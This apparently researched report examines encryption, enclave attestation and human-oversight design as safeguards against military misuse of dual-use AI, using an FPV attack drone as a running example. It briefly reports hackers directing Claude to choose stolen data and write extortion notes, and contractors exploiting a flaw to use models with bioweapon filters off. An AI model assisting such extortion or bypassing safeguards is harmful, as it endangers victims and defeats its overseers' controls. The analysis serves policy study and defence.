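# Encryption, human oversight by design and supply-chain auditing as safeguards for dual-use AI

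## The 2024 proposal and the misuse it was meant to stop

Dual-use AI is AI with both civilian and military uses. Software that lets a camera drone follow a cyclist can also steer an armed drone into a truck, and a rule against the weapon can easily cover the camera drone too. Encryption, human oversight by design and supply-chain auditing are safeguards that could limit the military misuse of such AI. Encryption makes data or a model unreadable to anyone without the key. Human oversight by design means building a system so that people can understand, approve, stop and review what it does. A supply-chain audit checks where a system's data, models, software and chips come from and which customers the system goes to.

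In September 2024, Anthony De Luca-Baratta and Josh Curtis, graduate students in international relations at Johns Hopkins University, proposed the three safeguards together in *How to Slow the Spread of Lethal AI*, published in The National Interest, a US foreign-policy magazine. They wanted the United States to treat weapons-relevant AI as "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), a label from US biosecurity policy for legitimate research that others could readily use to cause serious harm. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) had already suggested applying the DURC framework to language models.

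De Luca-Baratta and Curtis worried that cheap drones with AI that can find and follow a target would put precision weapons within reach of rogue states, criminal networks, terrorists and even private citizens. A first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies by watching its video feed through goggles, cost about $400 in Ukraine. An unguided artillery shell cost $800 to $9,000, and a Javelin anti-tank missile over $200,000. Both writers expected Washington to be grateful for Ukraine's cheap drones, but much less so once US adversaries copied the method.

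The essay put the success rate of FPV drones at 50 to 80 percent, which looks too high for manually flown drones. In a March 2025 report, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the rate at 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and around 70 to 80 percent with it. Euromaidan Press quoted the report in *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. At $400 a drone, excluding the AI module and the explosive, each hit costs $2,000 to $4,000 with manual flying and under $600 with AI. If Bondar's figures are right, the essay understated how much the software helps.

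De Luca-Baratta and Curtis also feared accidents. Ukrainian officials had described drones that cut their communications and let the onboard AI take over once the operator has locked onto a target. After that, neither jamming nor the operator can stop the drone. Researchers doubted that the algorithms could reliably tell friend from enemy or soldier from civilian.

They proposed an interagency task force that would define "AI DURC" precisely and set rules for handling it that were more coercive than biosecurity rules had been. They proposed this alongside tighter export controls, sanctions and limits on publishing code. They listed encryption, meaningful human oversight by design, robustness to misalignment and supply-chain auditing as examples of practices for the task force to consider. Robustness to misalignment means that a system keeps to the goals its designers intended, even under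 conditions they did not foresee. The authors mentioned all four practices in a single sentence of the essay and worked out none of them, leaving the task force to decide what to encrypt, who would hold the keys, which decisions need a person, and who would audit whom.

### The label and its fate in biosecurity

The meaning of "dual use" has changed over time. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which applied it in the 1990s to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction but also have peaceful purposes. Arms-control and export-control specialists now use it for anything with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates it covers any well-meant technology with a harmful second use, including cyberattacks and political manipulation. The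 Clinton administration reclassified most commercial encryption from a munition to a dual-use good in 1996, according to *Restricting dangerous research*, a history on the forum LessWrong.

Much of biology is dual-use in the broad sense, so biosecurity officials needed a narrower label. Dual use research of concern (DURC) is life-sciences research whose results "could be misapplied to do harm with no, or only minor, modification" and so pose a significant threat. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017 and set three tests for DURC. The research had to involve an organism or toxin on a list. Experts had to see a more than trivial likelihood that it would lead to one of nine outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or escapes existing immunity. And the research institution or its funder had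 to judge that the results met the DURC definition.

A scientist first assessed the project and flagged it to the federal agency that might fund it. A committee at the scientist's institution then checked the assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The experiments could not start until the agency approved that plan. Work that might produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential also went to the agency's parent department for further review. These requirements came with federal funding, so institutions that received none could choose whether to follow them.

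Critics thought the federal panel under the 2017 rules did little. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them.

On July 20, 2026, the government replaced this framework. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could have significant negative consequences for society. A single independent body reviews projects that might meet this definition. Agencies also may not fund life-sciences research in countries of concern, or research abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. The policy drops DURC as a regulated category and replaces the list of organisms with a general risk assessment. Scientists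 must attest in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a proposal is not covered, and violators can lose federal life-sciences funding for up to five years.

Implementation started slowly. The National Institutes of Health's notice of July 28, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), kept flagged projects on pause until agencies had set up the review body and issued guidance, with deadlines in mid-October and mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, as reported in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Even some scientists who favour tighter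 regulation feared that the policy's vague wording would complicate the rules, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

This is a mixed precedent for AI. Biosecurity officials have moved towards the coercion that De Luca-Baratta and Curtis wanted, but they started with a list of organisms and still rewrote their definitions repeatedly over fourteen years. No comparable list of dangerous algorithms exists, so a task force on AI would have to start with the kind of risk judgement that critics of the 2026 policy find vague. The new policy also does not cover purely computational research, even software that designs novel biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. It provides only an interagency group to monitor developments in AI for biology. Federal grants would give the government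 little leverage over AI in any case, since much of the innovation comes from private companies.

### The AI in question

Military recognition models find and classify objects in images, and Ukrainian firms put them on drones and on the gun turrets of ground robots. Decision-support systems recommend targets or courses of action to people, who then decide. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes software that picks out high-value targets from battlefield data, or simulates mission plans within limits that human operators set on geography, time and collateral damage. Ukraine's military already uses many platforms to analyse battlefield and intelligence data and speed up decisions, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*.

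General language models, the technology behind chatbots, handle text and computer code for almost any purpose. Some command software relies on them, and criminals use them too. Boulanin and colleagues describe a case, reported by the AI company Anthropic in August 2025, in which hackers had its model Claude choose which data to steal, set ransom amounts and write the threatening notes.

Who can interfere with a model depends on where it runs. A drone carrying a recognition model flies towards the enemy, who may recover the wreck. Decision-support software usually runs on machines that the army or its contractors control. A language model may run on its developer's servers, where the developer can watch for abuse and cut off a customer's access, or it may be downloaded and run on anyone's hardware.

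A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, and can also alter it by training it further on new examples. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download; press reports often call such models "open-source". Breaking Defense (2025), citing Bondar, reported that most of the algorithms guiding Ukraine's drones on their final approach derive from free, internationally available models. Ukrainian developers retrained public models on combat data and didn't need to steal anything or ask for a licence.

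A drone of the sort now common in Ukraine can serve as the running example. It is a cheap quadcopter with a camera and a warhead. A radio link carries video to the pilot and commands back, and jammers attack this link. A small onboard computer can be added as a module. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, a speaker describes a chip, sometimes with its own camera, that builders can attach to basically any platform. The chip can be modest because most of these drones fly only once, as an interviewee explains in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. It stores the weights of a small target-recognition model. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes an industry that prefers small models and small datasets to large, all-encompassing ones.

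In an attack, the pilot flies the drone to the area by radio. The model helps the pilot recognise objects in the video, and the pilot locks onto one. The computer then steers the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, even if the radio stops working. The Strategist reports that larger drones use the same kind of terminal guidance on targets more than 100 kilometres away.

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The example drone is not one, because a person still picks the target. A Ukrainian programmer who goes by "Jack" calls the present state "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. Making the drone autonomous is partly a matter of software. A builder could use the same parts and let the model choose among the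 objects it recognises, though the resulting weapon might be a poor one.

### Four misusers

Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as the deliberate use of a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Whether a use qualifies therefore depends on whose wishes count. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, has said it unequivocally opposes weaponising its products, but armies have used them on a massive scale anyway. By DJI's standard, a Ukrainian soldier who straps a grenade to one of its drones is misusing it, though few people in Washington would agree.

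Four kinds of misuser call for different safeguards. The first is the thief or captor, who gets hold of a model or device that its owner meant to keep. A spy may copy weights from a developer's servers, or a soldier may recover the example drone from a field and read the model off its chip. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* quotes Haruki Ueno, who attributed the difficulty to AI being software, which easily leaks or gets stolen over the internet. Persi Paoli and colleagues also describe "model extraction", in which an attacker without physical possession of a proprietary model duplicates it by sending it many queries and studying the answers.

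De Luca-Baratta and Curtis most feared the converter, a state or armed group that turns bought or freely available AI into a weapon. The converter may have acquired every part of the example drone openly: a hobby quadcopter, a commercial chip and an open-weight model. Civilian goods have been used in war before, and Boulanin and colleagues recall that Toyota's pick-up trucks became ISIS's favourite vehicle. They think AI differs because it lets less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, at a larger scale, and may create new ways of doing harm. Developers often miss the danger because many never considered a military use when they designed the product.

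A licensed customer can misuse a product by going beyond what its contract allows. For example, a border agency might buy the recognition model to spot smugglers' vehicles, and the country's army might then load it onto armed drones. Or a defence ministry might license a language model for translation and paperwork, and its officers might start asking it for target lists. The supplier knows who this customer is, unlike a thief or a converter, but may not know what the customer does with the product after delivery. The 2024 essay barely discusses this case.

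The last kind of misuser is authorized to use the system but does so carelessly or unlawfully. Boulanin and colleagues would class much of the careless use as accident, though it puts the people under the drone in just as much danger. An operator may trust the machine's output too much and miss what it does not flag, a tendency called automation bias. The model may also be wrong in ways its user never checked. Persi Paoli and colleagues give the example of a surveillance model that mistakes a civilian man for a combatant because most combatants in its training data were men. In some regions people customarily carry arms, and a system whose training data left this out may report them as threats. Performance also does not carry over between settings, so a system that passed its tests in the desert may do badly in snow.

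## The case for encryption

Advocates of encrypting dual-use AI argue that anyone who steals a developer's disk or picks up the example drone in a field gets a file of weights that is useless without the key, a long secret number. The common AES-256 standard allows 2²⁵⁶ different keys, about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all, so a thief has to find the key somewhere rather than guess it.

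Weights are the obvious thing to encrypt because they cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported $78 million for training the language model GPT-4 and estimated that running a model of this kind costs under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. A thief who has the weights needs only computers and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the structure of the weights. Nobody can then monitor the thief or enforce restrictions on the model's use. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states should keep the weights of the most advanced systems from terrorists and small pariah states, as part of a policy modelled on the nonproliferation of weapons of mass destruction.

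The example drone's model cost far less than $78 million, but an enemy who obtains the weights can put the same model on its own drones. The enemy can also test camouflage against the model in a workshop until the model no longer recognises a truck.

### At rest, in transit and in use

Banks have used encryption at rest and in transit for decades. Encryption at rest protects stored files. If the drone's weights were encrypted on its storage chip, someone who found it switched off could not read them unless the builder had stored the key with them. Encryption in transit protects data as it is sent, such as the update that brings a new model to the front or the radio link that carries the pilot's video and commands.

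Encryption in use is much harder, because running a model means doing arithmetic with its weights. Suppose a network multiplies a pixel's brightness of 120 by a weight of 0.7 to get 84. If encryption has turned the 0.7 into a random-looking string, the multiplication gives a meaningless result. Computers therefore normally decrypt the weights first and keep them in memory in plain form for as long as the model runs. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that on a rented server, the host's system software, another tenant or a person with physical access may be able to read them there. An enemy who recovers a crashed drone may be able to do the same if its battery is still connected.

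Engineers can protect a model's weights while it runs by decrypting them only inside a shielded part of the chip, or by using mathematical methods that work on encrypted numbers.

### The enclave and its key

A protected enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a chip that shields code and data from the rest of the machine while they are in use. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system never holds, so an administrator who copies that memory cannot read it. The hardware also detects attempts to alter the memory.

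The owner of the weights still needs to know that a genuine enclave with the right software is asking for the key, and not a laptop pretending to be one. Attestation provides the proof. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing a single character of the software would produce a completely different fingerprint. Engineers call this the measurement.
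2. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed statement also includes a random number that the key server has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement, and a new public key whose private half never leaves the enclave.
3. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. It can also look up whether anyone has reported the device lost.
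4. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it over. Only that enclave can open the message, decrypt the weights and run the model.

In a data centre, both the main processor and the GPU, the chip that does most of the AI arithmetic, have to be verified. In the set-up Asad and Grunseid describe, an Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU each supply a signed statement as proof, and the traffic between them is also encrypted. OpenAI has proposed the same principle for its own infrastructure, with weights that stay encrypted until they load onto a verified GPU, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*.

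On the example drone, the exchange would best take place on the workbench. Many small processors in phones and drones already have a protected area, though the builder would also have to extend that protection to the part that runs the neural network. A technician switches the drone on and connects it to a laptop that acts as the key server. The drone's chip measures its software and signs the resulting fingerprint. The laptop checks that the fingerprint is on its list and that nobody has reported the drone missing, then releases the key. The enclave decrypts the model, and the drone is ready to fly.

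The key has to be on board before jamming starts, which in practice means before take-off, so the enemy may recover both the key and the weights from a drone that comes down intact. An army might prefer to send the key by radio when the pilot locks onto a truck, because a drone lost on the way would then never have held it. But if jammers had already cut the link, the drone could not receive the key and could not run the model it needs to steer.

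Designers can make this less likely. The enclave can hold the key only in memory that is wiped when the power fails. It can also erase the key when a sensor registers a crash or an opened case, or let the key expire after an hour. Each measure can also disable a working drone. After a rough landing, a battery change or a two-hour wait in a trench, the crew would need a new key from a server they may not be able to reach.

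Giving every drone its own key provides limited protection. It lets the army refuse a key to a drone stolen from a depot, but all the drones in a batch decrypt the same weights, so extracting the weights from one drone exposes the model in all of them. Extraction is possible, since researchers with physical access to the hardware have extracted secrets from enclaves.

Unlike ordinary encryption, attestation makes access to the key depend on which software is running. If someone rewrites the drone's software so that the model picks its own targets, the fingerprint changes and the server withholds the key. Proposals for chips that enforce agreed rules rely on the same idea. However, attestation restrains only people who do not control the server, since an army that runs its own can add the new version to the approved list.

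### The cost of computing under encryption

Enclaves on data-centre GPUs now slow computation so little that speed is no longer a good reason to do without them. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two language models in Google's cloud with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid did the same on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with much larger models and carefully tuned software.

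| Model | Hardware | Task | Speed lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (7 billion parameters) | one H100 | answering requests | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion) | one H100 | answering requests | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | four B200s | answering requests | about 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | eight B200s | answering requests | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
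| In-house models (41 and about 43 billion) | eight B200s | training | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 percent for their two models because they divide the difference in speed by the slower speed. Users of the H100 also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first word of an answer.

The delay comes from the encrypted traffic to and from the GPU, which itself calculates as fast as before. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one instruction took 15.7 microseconds with the protection on and 3.45 without it. In their test program, which sends about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they recorded all the instructions in advance and submitted them as one bundle, the step took only 1.04 times as long. Standard software that doesn't bundle instructions this way loses 30 to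 40 percent of its performance, which suggests that tuning may explain much of the difference between the two studies.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, and they assumed without testing that the protection works. They also left out the time attestation takes. *EnclaveX* (2026) partly fills that gap. On a server with an Nvidia H200, adding its attestation system did not slow an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that was already running in an enclave.

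Decision-support software could use such enclaves today, since it usually runs on servers with a reliable connection to a key server. The figures are weak evidence about a drone's small computer, which has a different design and much less spare power.

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the chip, because the chip computes on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, someone wants a server to add 7 and 5 without revealing either number to it. She adds a secret 50 to the first and a secret 30 to the second, and sends 57 and 35. The server returns 92, and she subtracts 80 to get 12. Real schemes are far more elaborate and can multiply as well as add, and these two operations make up most of what a neural network does.

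Homomorphic encryption requires an enormous amount of extra computation. In CKKS, the scheme that language-model researchers favour, each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity, and eventually the computer has to run a computationally intensive refresh called bootstrapping. CKKS also cannot directly compute some of the functions inside a language model, so programmers approximate them with polynomials, and the small errors add up. Of the three models in *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under homomorphic encryption, the largest, Llama-3-8B, was the most sensitive to these errors.

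*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the fastest results so far. Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds to read an encrypted text of 128 tokens on one Nvidia H100 chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times don't include writing an answer. Without encryption, the same reading takes about two trillion operations (two for each parameter and token), which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. By this rough count, encryption makes the single chip about 10,000 times slower. Progress has been quick, though. BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, took 24.6 seconds on the older A100, compared with 602 seconds reported for the previous system.

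The method of You and colleagues would not suit the drone even with faster chips. It encrypts the user's text and the model's answer but leaves the weights unencrypted on the server. This protects a customer from the company that runs the model, which is the opposite of what the drone needs. One could encrypt the weights as well, using still more computation, but then the output would also be encrypted. To read the coordinates and steer by them, the drone would have to carry the decryption key, which the enemy could capture.

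Secure multi-party computation splits a secret among several computers. To share a weight of 7, its owner might give three servers the numbers 12, 30 and −35, which add up to 7 but reveal nothing separately. The servers can add shared numbers without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply them, and a language model needs billions of multiplications. *PUMA*, a three-server system from 2023 cited in *FESC* (2026), took about five minutes to produce a single token with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. It also needs fast, constant connections between the servers, so it is unsuitable for aircraft that may face jamming. An army would do better to split only the encryption key, so that any two of three officers can restore it but none can alone.

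### How far the laboratories have got

In 2024 RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels for the weights of the most advanced models. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Encryption or isolation it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | encrypted storage, on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | most professional opportunists | all keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
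| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | software interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state hackers | enclaves, where available |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | a completely isolated network; keys that nobody can recover by another route |

Encryption is a small part of the scheme, which consists mostly of guards, access logs, staff vetting and test attacks. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that enclaves were the next step for protecting weights, although they were not ready for production in mid-2024. Some experts thought SL3 would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. The 2026 measurements show that one missing piece of SL4 has since become available, at least on Nvidia's chips.

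In their own 2026 accounts, the laboratories either fell short of SL4 or were vague about where they stood. Anthropic wrote in its February risk report that it protected its strongest models against most non-state attackers. It did not claim protection against state programmes that target the company specifically or against sophisticated insiders, because stopping them would take more than it had yet achieved. This is roughly RAND's SL3 without protection against the most dangerous insiders. The report describes ten notable controls, including a requirement that a second employee approve access and a limit on how fast data can leave the network, which makes it slow to smuggle out several terabytes of weights. Enclaves are not among the ten, though the company redacted some details.

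The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The company says it cannot commit to this alone. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, staff doubted in May that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October they had built a prototype of their main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, mostly to find out how much it would slow people down. The company is due to harden its systems broadly by July 2027.

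Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4 depending on what a model can do, but AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, found no details that would make the plans credible. Hardware is another obstacle, because Google's own AI chips did not yet support enclaves, according to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Anthropic uses those chips alongside Amazon's and Nvidia's, and a spy will target the copy of the weights on the least protected chip. Outsiders can verify little of this, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits.

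### Locks on older weapons

Armies have put coded locks on weapons before. Around 1960 the United States kept nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe, under American guard but in some cases already loaded on allied aircraft. Members of Congress who toured the bases feared that an ally or a rogue officer could take a weapon. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for these weapons. These are coded switches inside the weapons that block arming until someone enters the right code, which higher command holds. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses. Designers buried the switch deep inside the weapon so that anyone trying to bypass it would have to take the weapon apart and would probably ruin it.

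Advocates of encryption want this result for AI, so that someone else may hold the device but cannot use it. Officers objected to the locks, as drone crews would today, because they worried that the codes would not reach them in a war. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. If Blair was right, soldiers may leave a lock open when they distrust it.

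Nuclear weapons are easier to lock than AI models, though. Guards notice when a bomb is missing, and the lock only has to hold until they get it back, but nobody can take back copied weights. A nuclear weapon also needs its code only once, from a command network built to survive an attack. A front-line unit may need keys for dozens of drones a day.

Anti-tamper rules are a closer match. The US Defense Department has had an anti-tamper policy since 1999, and a 2015 directive covers both domestic and export versions of American weapons. Weapons programme managers must identify critical technology and add measures that stop or slow anyone who tries to exploit it after capturing, buying or stealing the weapon. They can encrypt the software, coat a chip so that peeling off the coating destroys the chip, or fit sensors that wipe the memory when someone opens the case.

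Encryption that only delays access to a model can still be enough if the technology goes out of date before the protection fails. If developers retrain a drone's recognition model every few months, encryption that holds for a few months may be good enough. Encryption looks considerably better when judged on whether it provides this delay than on whether it makes a captured model useless, as promised.

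Cost is the harder question. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2004 that programme managers struggled to decide which technologies were critical, and that protection raised costs and caused delays when they added it late in development. A fighter jet's budget can absorb the extra cost. Even the maker of a $400 drone could afford a chip that stores a key securely, which sells for around a dollar, but the engineering and daily handling of keys would cost far more.

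### Which misusers it could stop

Encryption works best against theft or capture. Without the key, no one can read stored or transmitted weights, and an enclave makes it harder to steal them from a running machine. Encryption does not prevent model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to queries to copy it without access to the weights. RAND's levels include separate measures against this, such as limiting how many queries one account can make.

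A thief may also want to use a model rather than take its weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain an access key. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and encrypting them would have made no difference because the servers would still have decrypted them to run the models.

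Encryption does almost nothing to stop the converter as long as good models are free to download. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public, and Ukraine's drone builders mostly start from public models. De Luca-Baratta and Curtis seem to have understood this. Their essay in The National Interest also called for an executive order that would stop federally funded researchers and contractors from sharing code for advanced algorithms with potential combat uses, unless the Commerce Department's export-control bureau granted a waiver. Encryption could then protect whatever stayed secret, but stopping the converter would depend mostly on the ban on sharing code, which could not recall the models already in circulation.

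Encryption can prevent some misuse by licensed customers, but not all of it. A supplier that keeps control of the key server can tie a model to particular devices. If the border agency from the earlier example passed its smuggler-spotting model to the army, the armed drones' chips would not be on the supplier's list and would get no key. But if a defence ministry asks a language model for target lists instead of translations, the software and its fingerprint stay the same, so attestation detects nothing unusual. Encryption can even make this kind of misuse harder to spot, if it hides the ministry's questions from the supplier. Some suppliers already cannot or do not monitor how their models are used. Anthropic's models for US national-security customers run on classified networks, and the company wrote in February 2026 that it did not monitor their use.

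Encryption does not stop operators who are careless or break the law, because they are authorized to hold the key. A correctly decrypted model on an approved drone can still mistake an armed farmer for a soldier, and only a person in a position to question that identification can stop the attack.

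## The case for human oversight by design

Advocates of human oversight by design want a person to understand what the system is about to do before every attack, approve it, and be able to stop it. They want engineers to build in the features this requires from the start, because a crew cannot add them during combat.

The law of war places its duties on people. Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The example drone's recognition model only outputs a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.91", and the score would be the same if the truck were taking wounded people to hospital.

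Someone also has to answer for mistakes. A court can try a pilot or a commander but cannot punish a drone. If the model chose the target, the commander can argue that nobody could have foreseen the choice, and the programmer can argue that they knew nothing about the attack. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could then fairly be held responsible for the deaths, which made it wrong to use such weapons. One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing what it will hit is reckless, and courts already punish recklessness. This reply is convincing for a commander who knew the risks, but less so for one whose supplier had promised that the model was reliable.

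Advocates want the person in the chain of command to be able to judge a target and call off a strike, so a person's presence alone is not enough. A pilot who sees only a green box around a grey shape can press the button without judging what the shape is. Even with a clear view of a child stepping out beside the truck, a pilot cannot intervene without a way to call the drone back. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* rests on the same idea. According to Quiver Quantitative's summary of the bill, "ultimate human responsibility" means that an operator can understand, supervise and intervene.

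Advocates of human oversight by design are right about hardware and training, but they overstate their case about software. A drone's operator cannot abort a strike after lock-on unless the drone has a receiver that stays on, and a drone without storage keeps no record. If a model outputs only "truck", the pilot cannot tell how uncertain the identification is. Crews also need to practise with the controls before they depend on them. But a developer could add a confirmation step overnight with a software update, and a crew in a hurry could remove it just as quickly. Attestation could reveal the removal, but only to whoever runs the key server.

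### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

A person has the most control when they must approve each attack separately. The pilot of the example drone approves an attack by locking onto a truck, and the drone does not attack without that approval. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop".

Supervision with a veto, or a human "on the loop", reverses the default, so the system attacks unless someone intervenes. Navies accept this for the guns that defend ships against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second that radar first detects 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and several may come at once. There are also few civilians at sea whom the gun could mistake for a missile.

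The same arrangement is much riskier over a town. One supervisor might watch twenty drones, each giving the supervisor fifteen seconds to object before it attacks. If three of them find a target at the same moment, the supervisor has only five seconds to consider each one. If the supervisor looks away for those fifteen seconds, all three attacks go ahead.

A commander can also set limits in advance and leave the rest to the machine. Israel's Harpy, a drone designed to destroy air defences, circles over an area and dives at radars that switch on. The commander has to judge a whole class of possible attacks before launch, and that judgement depends on how well the commander can predict what will be there. The prediction may be good for air-defence radars in a known area over the next hour, but it will be poor for "trucks" on a road that refugees also use. Setting limits in advance is the weakest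 of these arrangements, but armies facing heavy jamming find it attractive because it is the only one that needs no radio link.

### The safeguards on the example drone

Designers can combine these arrangements, and most of the individual features are cheap. Their value depends on how well they still work when a jammer cuts the link.

| Design element | On the example drone | After the link is lost |
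|---|---|---|
| Confirmation step | The computer proposes a target and waits for the pilot to confirm it | The confirmed attack can continue; nobody can confirm a new target |
| Abort command | The pilot presses a button and the drone climbs away with its warhead disarmed | Nothing, unless the drone breaks off by itself when the signal stops |
| Limits on area, duration and target type | Before take-off, the crew loads a map boundary, a time limit and a list of permitted targets | All of them, as far as the drone's sensors and model are reliable |
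| Display of uncertainty | The screen shows the model's score and the next most likely label | The pilot sees nothing, but the computer can still break off if the score falls too low |
| Two-person approval | A second person has to confirm the target as well | Only approvals from before the loss |
| Logs | The ground station records the video, the model's proposals and each person's actions | The record on the ground ends; the record on board usually burns with the drone |

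Even with a working link, the pilot has little time to use the abort command. At 20 metres a second, the computer-steered final approach of 100 to 1,000 metres lasts between 5 and 50 seconds. If the pilot needs two seconds to notice a child and press the button, the drone flies another 40 metres in that time. With a lock at 100 metres, the pilot can therefore abort only in response to something that happens in the first three seconds.

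Designers also have to choose what the drone does when it loses the pilot's signal. If it always breaks off the attack, an enemy can defeat every drone with a jammer, and the guidance module loses the advantage the army bought it for. Bondar's estimates of hit rates with and without autonomous navigation suggest how much an army would give up. If the drone always continues, the pilot's decision goes out of date before the drone reaches its target.

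A compromise is to let the drone continue for a limited time and only towards the object the pilot chose. Suppose the pilot confirms a truck at 600 metres, 30 seconds away, and the link fails. The truck then passes behind a barn, and four seconds later a truck comes out on the other side. The computer cannot be certain that it is the same one. If the drone attacks anyway, it may have selected a target that no person approved, which would make it an autonomous weapon. A cautious designer would make it break off the attack, but an army that had watched several of its drones turn away from real targets might ask the designer to change this.

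The time limit is the most dependable of the limits in the table. A map boundary usually relies on satellite navigation, which armies jam along with the radio. A list of permitted targets relies on the recognition model, whose mistakes are the reason for having the limits. A clock needs neither, and it also roughly limits the area the drone can reach. A drone flying at 20 metres a second with 60 seconds left can travel at most about 1,200 metres, ignoring wind.

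Displaying uncertainty helps only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 objects that score 0.9 as trucks are trucks. Neural networks often produce scores that are too high, especially in scenes unlike their training data, which may include a front line after a snowfall. Showing the second most likely label can help more than adding a decimal place to the score, because a pilot who sees "Truck 0.55, ambulance 0.40" has a reason to look again.

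Requiring two people to approve each target adds little protection if most of their mistakes come from the video they both watch. If each person misses one wrong target in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But if eight of the ten misses per hundred come from a picture too blurred for anyone to read, the second person cannot catch those eight, and the pair still misses about eight in a hundred. A second source, such as another drone's camera or a scout on the ground, would help more than a second person watching the same video.

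Although logs cannot stop the attack they record, they let investigators find out whether the pilot had a clear picture and how long the pilot looked at it, and developers can use them to correct the model. For that purpose, the ground station has to store the compressed picture the pilot saw, rather than a sharper version from the drone's memory.

### Judgment, control and the stop button

Lawmakers and diplomats have tried to put the demand into words in several ways, and the differences matter for the drone.

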